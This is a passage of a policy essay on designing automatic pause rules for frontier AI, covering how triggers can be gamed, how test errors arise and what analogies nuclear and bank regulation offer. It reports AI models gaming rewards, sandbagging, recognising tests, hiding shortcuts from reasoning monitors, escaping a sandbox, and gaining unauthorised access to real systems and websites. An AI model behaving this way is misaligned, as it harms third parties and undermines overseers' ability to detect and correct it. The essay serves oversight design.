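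OpenAI staff replied that the figures are easy to adjust, and they are probably right. Developers could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and all use the same test text. But someone has to choose the text and the method of adjustment, and each choice will favour some developers.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, so it could be extremely capable and never come near the limit. Anyone would notice this trick, but a company could try subtler ones. Auditors might catch them by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further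 to bring out an ability the company had hidden.

Auditors would also face cases where the company may have done nothing wrong. For example, a developer might have good technical reasons to start training its models to predict several tokens at once, which could change the loss. Larsen and colleagues admit it may be unclear what counts as gaming the measure. A rule that limits loss would therefore need someone to decide such cases, and Pachocki's post does not name anyone to do so.

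Critics disagree about how serious this is. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a company could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim answers that most other plausible measures are easier to game. Larsen and colleagues also think a loss limit is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. This comparison is what matters for strict construction, because every trigger leaves some room for interpretation and a regulator has to pick the one that leaves the least.

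Larsen and colleagues would like companies to adopt the limit, although they prefer other ways of slowing down. Apart from reinforcement learning, they worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods and could use them all at once when the limit ended. Alaga and Schuett had the same worry about pauses. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods.

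### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Most of the triggers in companies' frameworks are described in words. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, gives as an example the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators can test something like this by having novices simulate the main steps, some with a model and some without, and comparing their success rates. Suppose 10% succeed without the model and 15% with it. A developer can describe this as a gain of only five percentage points, while a critic can describe it as a 50% increase in the success rate. The trigger's wording does not settle whether that increase counts as help.

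In February 2026, a disagreement of this kind led to an accusation of lawbreaking. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the company's Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). According to Fortune, the framework requires special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

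OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. On that reading, a model that was very good at hacking would not need them if it could not work by itself for long periods.

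In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model reached the framework's High threshold, but treated it as High anyway. This is strict construction in Wein's sense, because OpenAI counted a doubtful case as a crossing. But when deciding which safeguards the crossing required, OpenAI chose the reading that required fewer.

OpenAI may well have meant the clause that way all along. But it explained the clause in a document it released with the model, when it already knew the consequences of each reading, and even an honest company would find those hard to ignore. If OpenAI had published the same explanation six months earlier, the Midas Project could still have called the rule too weak, but it would have had much less reason to accuse OpenAI of breaking the rule.

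A court might not resolve such doubts the way Wein would. If a judge applied strict construction in the lawyers' sense to a penalty under SB 53, the judge could side with the developer because the developer's framework was badly written. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance, as Fortune noted, but a company that sincerely holds one of two reasonable readings has a good defense against that charge too. If legislators want doubtful cases to count as failures, they probably have to say so in the law.

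A second dispute followed the break-in at Hugging Face. In July, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune that the internal OpenAI model involved seemed to meet the criteria for Critical cyber ability. Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a "plain reading" of the framework supported the same conclusion, because the model had operated independently. But the definition of Critical refers to attacks on many well-defended critical systems, or to new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. People can disagree about whether Hugging Face is a well-defended target and whether one break-in is enough. According to OpenAI's announcements, the company's first Critical finding came in August and concerned Astra.

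A developer can't remove every ambiguity from a sentence, but it can limit the damage by tying each phrase to particular tests and scores before running the tests, letting an outside body settle the remaining cases, and applying any new explanation only to later models. A score could then require someone to check for the danger the sentence describes.

### Excuses that attack the result and excuses that accept it

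Even if everyone agrees that the score is on the wrong side of the threshold, the developer may dispute the result by saying that the test was broken or that the model had seen the answers in training. If either claim is true, the model may never have had the dangerous ability. The developer may instead accept the result but ask to go ahead anyway, arguing that it meant no harm, that a rival has already released a similar model, or that users need this one.

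Strict liability forbids only excuses that accept the test result. A pause rule should still allow the objection that the test was wrong, because tests often are. The funder Open Philanthropy warns that if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations of AI abilities are "not on track" to fill that role.

Even the best-known tests are often flawed. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, once the standard test of a model's general knowledge, contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. If someone had set a trigger at 95%, a model that reached it would probably have been trained on the answer key.

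Errors of this sort can therefore make a model seem to lack an ability it has as easily as they can make it seem to have one it lacks. A developer has much more reason to look for mistakes that made its model fail than for mistakes that let it pass. If only failures are rechecked, nearly all the corrections will favour release. An outside body should also check some of the passes, and fix errors in the test whether they led to passes or failures.

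Contamination can also make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. A model that has seen the answers to an ability evaluation looks more dangerous, while one that has seen a behaviour or safeguard evaluation may have learned to behave well only on that test, and so looks safer.

OpenAI handled suspected contamination sensibly when it gave Astra fresh problems instead of arguing that the perfect ExploitBench score meant nothing. A rule can require this by treating any challenge to a result as a request for a new test and keeping the model at its current stage until the new result arrives, so that the developer can't gain time by arguing.

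If a developer accepts the result but offers an excuse, that excuse should get much less weight, though the reason depends on the excuse. A developer's good intentions may matter to a court deciding on a fine, but they are irrelevant to whether the model should stay paused.

Developers who appeal to users' needs are sometimes right, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders want the same abilities as attackers. But those needs usually justify a narrower exception than the developer is asking for. If hospitals and banks need a model to find flaws in their software, the developer can release it only to them. OpenAI did roughly this when it limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

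A rival's release is the hardest excuse to dismiss, because pausing one more model protects few people if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written versions of this excuse into their frameworks.

The excuse becomes a problem when several developers cite each other's models. Suppose attackers have no chance of causing a disaster within a year if neither of two such models is available, a 10% chance if one is, and an 11% chance if both are. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would lower the risk by only one percentage point, yet withdrawing both would lower it by eleven. A rule that accepts the excuse from each developer separately would therefore leave both models in use.

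Unlike a single company, an official who can stop both models can take all eleven points into account. The excuse is therefore a reason to look at the rival's model too. If nobody can stop the rival, the excuse becomes stronger, but the company that benefits from it still shouldn't decide how strong it is.

### How often a failure is real

Whether a developer deserves a retest depends on how often tests give false alarms. In the earlier example of 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a safe model had a 64% chance of failing at least one.

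Requiring a second independent failure before the pause makes false alarms much rarer. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing a given test, its chance of failing that test twice is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Over 20 tests, the chance of at least one confirmed failure is 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 5%. But the rule also misses more real dangers. If each test detects a real danger 90% of the time, two tests in a row both detect it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the share of dangers missed rises from 10% to 19%.

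How worrying a particular failure is depends on how common the danger is, as well as on these figures. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 models (2%) are dangerous and the other 9,800 are safe. One round of testing flags 180 of the dangerous models and 490 of the safe ones, so a model that fails has a 27% chance of being dangerous (180 out of 670). A second round flags 162 of those 180 dangerous models and about 25 of those 490 safe ones, so a model that fails twice has an 87% chance of being dangerous.

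In this example, one failure raises the chance of a serious danger from 2% to 27%. A developer that says "it is probably a false alarm" would be right, but a 27% chance may easily justify a short hold while someone runs the test again.

The retest rule could be changed to catch more dangerous models. A regulator could order two retests after each failure and confirm the failure if the model fails either one. A dangerous model would then avoid a pause only by passing the first test or both retests, and a safe model would still be paused only if it failed at least two tests by chance.

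| When a failure counts | Real danger detected | Safe model stopped by at least one of 20 tests | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one failed test | 90% | 64% | 27% |
| After a failed test and a failed retest | 81% | 5% | 87% |
| After a failed test and at least one failure in two retests | 89% | 9% | 79% |

This arrangement requires one more retest, but it detects almost as many dangerous models as a single test and removes most of the false alarms. The rule must fix the number of retests beforehand and must not let a single pass clear the model. If a developer could retest three times after a failure, and one pass were enough, a dangerous model would be caught only if it failed four times in a row, which would happen just 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time.

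### When two tests share a mistake

All these calculations assume that errors in the tests are independent, which they often won't be. If a scoring program wrongly counts a harmless answer as a working attack, it will do so again in the retest. Two tests by the same team may rest on the same misunderstanding of what an attacker needs.

Suppose half of all false alarms come from a cause that would recur, so a safe model that has failed once has a 50% chance of failing again. The probability of a double false alarm on one test is then 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, ten times what it was. Over 20 tests, a safe model has a 1 − 0.975²⁰ = 40% chance of at least one confirmed failure, instead of 5%. If the two tests still detect 81% of real dangers, the chance that a confirmed failure is real falls from 87% to 40%.

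A useful retest therefore changes whatever might have gone wrong in the original. New questions deal with contamination but not with a faulty scoring program, and a new scoring program doesn't help if both teams have misjudged the danger. OpenAI's V8 problems for Astra were new, but they came from the same company. Its expert-led assessments were a more independent check, because people used the model against real software and could see whether the attacks worked.

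Shared errors can also let dangerous models pass. If testers at two organisations both fail to bring out an ability because neither gave the model the right tools, two passes are hardly better evidence than one. Some models may also cause this error by behaving differently when they recognise a test.

### Models that recognise tests

By early 2026 this was a general problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews recent research, found that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, which could cause developers to miss dangerous abilities before release. Google now treats the problem as part of its ordinary assessment, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in the chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Astra could underperform undetected when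 testers told it to, but that does not show that it would do so unasked.

Pachocki expects that as models' losses fall, they will get even better at recognising tests and training, and today's main methods of checking alignment will work less well. If he is right, the models that a loss limit is meant to stop are also the ones whose other test results are least trustworthy. This also supports his proposal, because loss measures how well a model predicts and doesn't depend on how it answers an evaluator.

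A developer could occasionally cite a model's awareness of a test as an excuse for a failure, for example by saying that the model attacked a simulated target only because it could tell the target was not real. This excuse disputes the result, and a more realistic test could check it. The excuse is weak for now, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a test when they attacked a real company.

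Recognition mostly causes missed dangers, though, and these can greatly change what a pass means. In the earlier example, 2% of models are dangerous, and a test that detects 90% of them also passes 95% of safe models. A model that passes then has only a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models that would have failed instead hide the danger and pass, detection falls to 45%, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to about 1.2%. The test then reduces the original risk by less than half, but the pass looks the same.

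Developers can make this worse without meaning to. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which it accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. The model discussed shortcuts openly much less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention more than tripled. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes while reasoning.

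A pause rule could create the same temptation. If alarms from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can stop a launch, a developer has a reason to train the model until the alarms stop. The developer might believe it had fixed the behaviour when it had only taught the model not to write about it. A rule that uses such a monitor as a trigger should forbid training against the monitor and require someone to look for the behaviour by other means.

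Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google built to tempt it to do so. This is good news, but the model may have known it was being tested, which would make the result less reassuring. The rule can let a developer go ahead after such a pass, since otherwise no model could ever proceed. But if the model later does something dangerous in use, the developer should not be able to cite the pass as an excuse, because the test may have missed the danger.

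## How fixed and how heavy should the consequence be?

The last two of Wein's six features, mandatory punishment and harsh penalty, can occur separately. The compulsory phone call to a student's parents is a certain but light consequence, and the order against Fable 5 is a rare but heavy one.

For deterrence, certainty and severity can partly replace each other. Suppose ten models fail an evaluation in a year. Under one rule, every developer must pause its failed model for nine days. Under another, officials pause one of the ten, chosen at random, for 90 days. A developer that cares only about its average loss expects to lose nine days under either rule.

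The two rules are very different as precautions, because the first holds back all ten models while someone checks them and the second lets nine failed models go ahead unchecked. Since a pause is mainly a precaution, making it certain matters more than making it long, provided it lasts long enough for a proper check. A heavy consequence also gives testers more reason to ignore a failure.

### When a stop is worth its cost

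The simplest test is to stop a model when *pH* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* is the harm it would do if it were, and *C* is the cost of stopping it. This is the same as *H*/*C* > 1/*p*.

In the earlier example of 10,000 models, a model that failed one test had a 27% chance of being dangerous. Stopping it is worthwhile if the harm a dangerous model would do is more than about 3.7 times the loss from the stop (1 ÷ 0.27). For a model that also failed a retest, the chance was 87%, so the harm only has to be more than about 1.15 times the loss.

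One failure may be enough to justify a short hold but not a long pause, because a long pause delays the model much more. Suppose a dangerous model would do 400 units of harm and each day of delay does 1 unit. A hold for a retest takes 2 days, and a pause to fix the model takes 180. After one failure, the expected harm from the model is 0.27 × 400 = 108 units, which is far more than the 2 units from the hold but less than the 180 from the pause. After a confirmed failure, it is 0.87 × 400 = 348 units, so the pause is worthwhile too.

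This comparison flatters the hold, however. Two days of delay prevent very little if the developer releases the model on the third day whatever the retest shows. The hold is valuable because the result can change what happens next. Of the 670 models that fail the first test, about 187 fail again and go into a pause. The developers release the other 483, including 18 dangerous ones. If a pause always fixes the problem, the average costs per failed model are:

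| Response to one failed test | Cost of delay | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model at once | 0 | 108 | 108 |
| Pause it for 180 days | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Hold it for 2 days, then pause it only if it fails again | 52 | 11 | 63 |

The hold is much better than immediate release, although nearly three-quarters of the models it stops are safe. It would still be better if the retest took a month, but beyond about a month and a half, the delay to the safe models would outweigh the harm prevented.

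### What the formula leaves out

A developer that holds a model today can still release it next week, but nobody can retrieve stolen weights or undo an attack. The formula leaves out the value of keeping both choices open. It also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 400,000 as equal to a certain loss of 400, although a society could absorb the smaller loss many times and might not recover from the larger one. For the worst dangers, a regulator therefore has good reason to stop a model somewhat earlier than the formula recommends.

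Some losses from delay are also permanent, such as the deaths of patients a useful model might have helped cure. These losses belong in *C* along with the developer's lost sales.

The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gains and who loses. A regulator can count harm to strangers that a developer would ignore, but the developer and its customers still bear the losses from a pause, even when a false alarm means it protected no one. Public compensation for false alarms would be fairer, but it would also weaken the developer's incentive to pass the first time, so it should probably cover only part of the loss.

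The worst problem is that nobody can check the estimates. The 27% figure assumes that 2% of the models tested are dangerous. If the true share were 10%, a model that failed once would have a 67% chance of being dangerous, and the harm would need to be only 1.5 times the cost of stopping to justify a pause. If the true share were 0.2%, the chance would be about 3.5%, and the harm would need to be about 29 times the cost. A manager who wants to release the model can argue for 0.2%, and no test result will disprove it.

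Much the same difficulty led Koessler and colleagues to say that risk estimates should inform developers' decisions without determining them. The formula is most useful to people writing a rule, who can try a range of estimates before any launch depends on the answer. If they decide that one failure should lead to a short hold and a confirmed failure to a pause, whoever applies the rule only has to establish how many times the model has failed.

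### Models that people already depend on

Shutting down a released model is more disruptive than holding back an unreleased one, because customers lose something they already have. If a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records and the developer switches it off without warning, staff must return to an older method the same day, perhaps with too few people to do the work. The disruption is greatest at first and falls as the hospital finds a substitute. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic suspended it, so few customers can have come to rely on it. The same order a year later could have done much more damage.

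The danger from a model in use is also more immediate, because attackers may already have access. So the response has to be fast, but it can often be narrow. The developer could block the dangerous function, limit the model to known customers or move everyone back to the previous model. A complete shutdown makes sense when none of these would contain the danger, for example if attackers can get around every block. A rule that always required a shutdown would be too heavy for most failures of released models.

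A developer's own staff may rely on an unreleased model for research, but the developer can often stop the risky part of the work and continue with the rest. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to catch escape attempts. By the end of August, most of this training had resumed, but some environments remained off until staff could review them by hand.

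Anthropic had used similar measures earlier in the year. In February, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them and reinstated those only after fixing them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were pausing some training and releases but that neither was stopping.

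These were fairly light consequences, and Anthropic could have made some of them automatic. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Automatically pausing each flagged environment until a second reviewer had checked it would have delayed some useful training, but it would also have made a mistaken dismissal less likely to keep a flawed environment in use.

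### Shutdown rules at nuclear plants

American nuclear power plants operate under a rule much like an automatic pause. A plant's licence contains "limiting conditions for operation", which specify, for example, the safety equipment that must be working. If the plant no longer meets a condition, the operator has a set time to correct the problem or shut down the reactor. The duty to shut down applies whether or not the operator was careless.

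The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can nevertheless let the plant keep running. Under *Notices of Enforcement Discretion*, an appendix to the NRC's enforcement manual, staff may decide not to enforce a condition when a plant unexpectedly and temporarily fails to meet it. Suppose a licence allows three days to repair a backup pump, but the replacement part will arrive on the fourth. The operator can ask for a notice covering the extra day. Under NRC guidance, operators can ask before they break the condition, so they don't have to choose between shutting down and breaking the rules first.

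The NRC allows this partly because a shutdown can create risks. It puts a reactor through a "transient", a change in conditions such as power, temperature and pressure. Avoiding an unnecessary transient is the first ground for discretion in NRC guidance. The NRC gives the example of a uranium enrichment plant with a broken safety feature, where an unnecessary shutdown could put the plant into a condition that requires that feature. In severe weather, staff can also weigh the harm to the public of a plant not operating against the hazards of letting it continue.

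By Wein's strict standard, these notices keep the shutdown rule from being a mandatory punishment, as the written exceptions do for the Gun-Free Schools Act. But the rule is much more automatic than OpenAI's framework, which lets the company's own leaders accept the remaining risk. A nuclear plant must shut down unless an outside regulator grants a waiver, so the duty remains if the regulator does nothing.

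The NRC guidance also mentions a ground for waivers that does not concern safety, which is avoiding unnecessary delays to planned activities, including starting up a plant. An AI rule should not copy that ground, because almost any developer could describe a pause before a launch as an unnecessary delay.

Staff may also use a waiver power unevenly. In May 1994, the NRC found that its staff were applying the policy inconsistently and set up a team to review it.

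The best argument for nuclear waivers, that a sudden shutdown can itself be dangerous, applies only partly to AI. Suddenly stopping a model that helps run a hospital could be dangerous, but holding back an unreleased model rarely is. Waivers should therefore be much harder to get before release than after.

### Capital triggers for banks

A compulsory consequence can still fail if its trigger comes too late, as American bank regulation shows. The rules were a response to regulators who had too often been lenient. In 1991, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 cases and concluded that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of them. GAO's *Bank Supervision* also found that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest measures available for their capital problems. It recommended tripwires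 that would require prompt and forceful action.

Congress created such a system, called "prompt corrective action", the same year. Its main triggers depend on a bank's capital, roughly what would be left for the owners after the bank paid its debts. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the federal fund that insures deposits.

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) describes five capital categories for banks, based on several ratios. One compares total capital with the bank's assets, giving riskier assets more weight. A bank needs at least 10% on this measure to be in the top category. Below 8%, it is undercapitalised and must carry out a plan to rebuild its capital. Below 6%, it drops another category and faces stricter measures. If its tangible equity, a narrower measure of capital, falls to 2% of total assets, regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days.

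Regulators who find a bank unsafe for other reasons can also treat it as if it were in a lower capital category, after giving it notice and a chance to be heard. This discretion lets them be stricter than the capital figures require.

The first serious trial of the system came with the financial crisis that began in 2007. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. By the end of that period, few had recovered:

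| What had happened to the bank | Number of banks |
|---|---|
| It had failed | 270 |
| It was still undercapitalised or on the regulators' list of problem banks | 223 |
| It had been dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund | 46 |
| It was open, adequately capitalised and off the problem list | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, although preventing such losses was a main purpose of the system. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first crossing a trigger, and their median loss was 29.1%. After GAO adjusted for differences in the banks' finances, losses were one to three percentage points lower at banks that had crossed a trigger, but the difference was not statistically significant.

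The triggers often left very little time. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters. The system was built on the assumption that banks would move down one category at a time, but 40% of the failed banks that crossed a trigger had skipped the first of the three lowest categories. For 39 banks, the first trigger they crossed was the one that generally required closure.

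Capital was a late sign of trouble because a bank's loans can go bad well before the losses appear in its capital. In early 2008, bad loans made up about 4.5% of assets at banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, compared with 1.25% at similar healthy banks. GAO's statistical model combined bad loans with other warning signs. For banks that would fail without crossing a capital trigger, it estimated about a 20% chance of failure within a year, compared with about 3% for healthy banks. By the simple test above, a 20% chance justifies a measure that costs less than a fifth of the loss it would prevent.

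Regulators already had most of this evidence and the power to act on it, but they often waited. That weakens the case for leaving the decision to them, even though they could consider all the evidence. GAO reviewed 252 failed banks and found that more than 80% had been on a watch list within two years of failing, with a median of 631 days from listing to failure. It also examined 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009. Regulators took no enforcement action against half of them until the last 180 days before failure, and none against 28% until the last 90. They acted sooner in later cases.

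The experience supports earlier compulsory triggers more than it supports greater discretion. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and 23 of the 29 specialists it surveyed wanted to modify the system. Twelve put an extra trigger among their three preferred changes, six chose more flexibility, and two chose abolition. These opinions don't show that a revised system would work, but they came from people who had just seen the old one perform badly.

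Lower or more numerous triggers would also catch more healthy banks. GAO warned that these banks might spend money on unnecessary measures, and that a higher capital requirement could lead banks to lend less. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it decides how wide to make a buffer. A light first consequence makes an early trigger easier to accept, because each false alarm does less harm.

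GAO's figures probably understate what the system achieved because they compare only banks that got into trouble. Regulators said that many other banks held extra capital to stay clear of the triggers, and some of those may have survived because of it. The crisis was also unusually sudden. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) reported that regulators had implemented the system appropriately, but that its reliance on capital and the severity of the downturn had limited its effectiveness.

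The regulators also said that state officials often came under heavy pressure not to close a bank, and that the compulsory steps gave them the power and a procedure to do so. They said the 90-day limit gave potential buyers time to examine a failing bank, which led to higher bids. But some officials and an industry group thought that large banks with too little capital were more likely than small ones to receive financial help or extra time. A leading AI developer might expect similar treatment, especially if the government depended on its models.

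The banks' experience also suggests that an AI rule with several steps should allow some to be skipped. Regulators went straight to the heavier step with banks that entered the system in the lowest category, and a developer should likewise have to take the heavier step immediately if a model's first bad result is extreme.

### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

In October 2026, Anthropic chose a much lighter response to a different kind of failure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four things Claude did during tests or internal work. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged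 to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases found so far had minimal real-world effects.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Customers could still use Claude. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, adds that the suspension covers all internal evaluations and will last until Anthropic is confident that it can monitor and control its agents.

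The restriction's severity seems about right. The behaviour had already occurred several times, so a repeat was likely, but the harm had been small. A minimally disruptive restriction therefore passes the harm-and-cost test. Withdrawing Claude from every customer would probably have failed it, since the disruption would have far outweighed the harm so far.

The timing is easier to criticise, because a clear warning had come in the summer. The UK AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of the 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The Institute published its report on August 4 and has since stopped enabling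 internet access by default in its cyber tests.

By August 31, Anthropic had asked outside testers to run cyber evaluations of unreleased models without internet access by default, and was doing the same itself. It did not announce the wider suspension until October. A rule written beforehand could have required Anthropic to disconnect all evaluations from the internet in August, including those unrelated to cybersecurity, and allowed it to reconnect each kind after checking it. It is unclear how many of the unintended actions this would have prevented. Anthropic discovered them in a review that began in July, and some happened during internal use rather than in evaluations.

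The condition for ending the suspension is also vague, because only Anthropic can judge whether it is confident. A nuclear operator, by contrast, can show others that it has repaired a pump. Anthropic could instead promise to restore access once its monitors had stopped, say, 99 of 100 staged attempts to misuse a website, designed by an outside evaluator. This would also make it harder to leave the suspension in place indefinitely. According to Сизов, Anthropic admits that its alignment training is not yet good enough for skills such as searching the web and using a computer, and tests without live access are a worse way to study those skills.

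## A sample rule that shows where discretion belongs

Anthropic chose to cut its internal evaluations off from the internet, and it will choose when to reconnect them. As a middle position, a rule could make such a stop start automatically but let it end only when someone has examined the evidence and judged that the danger is under control.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses an escalator's stop button to show why it matters how a stop begins. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Any of them could have stopped the escalator, but someone had to decide to do it. Perez adds that stopping an escalator for no reason can also injure people. Staff at an AI company who see a bad result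 just before a launch have much more reason than those riders not to act.

### The draft rule

The draft below is an original illustration, and its figures are only starting points.

1. *Testing.* A developer must run every test on a published list, with a stated minimum effort, on each frontier model. It must do so at fixed points in training, before wide internal use, before release, every three months after release, and within three days of a credible outside report of a failure. If a test is not ready, the model waits.
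2. *Reporting.* The developer must report any result past a published threshold to an independent review body within 24 hours.
3. *Hold.* The model then stays at its current stage for up to 14 days. Training and any wider use stop, but safety work may continue. If the model is already public, the developer must block the dangerous function, or withdraw the model if it can't.
4. *Retest.* A tester chosen by the review body runs two new tests. Passing both ends the hold, and failing either confirms the failure. The review body may discard a faulty test but must then order another. If time runs out, it must decide on the evidence it has.
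5. *Pause.* After a confirmed failure, the review body decides which activities must stop and who may still use the model, and publishes its reasons. General release must wait for clause 6.
6. *Resumption.* The published list names the protections required for each danger and the test for each protection. The pause ends when an outside tester shows that they work on this model.
7. *Waiver.* Two officials from separate bodies may together waive a stop that would seriously endanger health or safety. They must publish their reasons and an expiry date no more than 14 days away. Lost sales and a rival's release are not grounds.

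The draft rule allows discretion in using evidence but not in producing it. Nobody may skip a test, withhold a result or continue during a retest. People still decide whether a test was valid, what form a pause takes, whether protections work, and whether stopping would do harm.

Parts of this rule have precedents. Magic, an AI coding company, has promised to halt development if its tests for dangerous abilities are not ready when its models pass certain benchmark scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that the company also set out when and how it would withdraw a released model, which clause 3 tries to do. Clause 5 is even less novel, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and lists conditions for halting deployment among their shared components.

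The 14 days have to cover two retests by people who may never have seen the model. In June, the US government was seeking a voluntary 30-day look at frontier models before release, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. A hold that began early in that period would often add no delay. With the costs and error rates assumed earlier, a 14-day hold with two retests costs about 76 units per failed model, compared with 108 for immediate release.

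The retest has to be independent of both the developer and the model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes quarantining any test materials that the system under evaluation has influenced or generated until someone can rebuild them from independent sources. A developer that used the model to help write the test questions would therefore have to replace them.

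### What it takes to end a pause

Clause 6 is the hardest to write because there is little to copy. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop, and none fully explains when operation may resume. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reaches a similar conclusion about companies' frameworks and the research behind them. Its author found plenty of figures for the level of ability that should force a developer to act, but the only ones for how good the protections must be before work restarts were security levels for protecting model weights. The author used Claude for this search and may have missed something, but the result agrees with Perez's survey.

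The post describes what can happen without such figures. OpenAI had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model got around its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. To test new monitoring, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones, and it restored limited access. In the passages the post quotes, OpenAI does not say what share the safeguards caught or what share would have been enough.

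The post also calls OpenAI's condition for resuming work on a Critical model circular, because development must stop until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. "Circular" is a little unfair, since OpenAI does have to specify something. But OpenAI can specify its safeguards after it knows which ones its model would pass, whereas the draft requires them to be listed before the test.

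*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* would forbid a system that has caused losses from resuming until its safeguards have been validated against the ability it has shown. Suppose the list requires a misuse classifier to block at least 99 of 100 staged attempts. A classifier with a true block rate of 95% has about a 4% chance of passing. One with a true rate of 99% has about a 74% chance, so some developers with good safeguards will need a second try.

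Even a passing result gives less assurance than it seems to. If a classifier has a 99% chance of blocking each attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the developer closes an account after three attempts, and the attacker can't open another, the chance is about 3%. The list should therefore set a standard for the combined protections.

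The rule should also say where the safeguards must be switched on. The day after OpenAI described its new safeguards, it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation deliberately run without them. Leaving them off was sensible because the evaluation was meant to measure cyber ability. But if a pause ends because certain protections work, it should start again when someone turns them off, unless something equally strong replaces them, such as real isolation from the internet.

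### A faulty test

Suppose a scoring program counts harmless answers as working attacks, and a model fails just before its release. The developer's engineers suspect the program. They must still report the failure within 24 hours and keep the model on hold, but they can include their evidence with the report. The outside tester writes new problems and scores them by running each attack against a real copy of the software. By day six the model has passed both retests, and the hold ends. The review body then withdraws the scoring program and checks the other models it scored.

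The developer has lost six days because of somebody else's mistake. The draft offers no compensation, although a legislature could add some.

Outside testers make mistakes too. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model in development had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured something, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A developer that doubts a retest can ask the review body to discard it and order another. The model stays paused in the meantime, so the developer gains nothing by raising weak objections.

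### A real danger with protections ready

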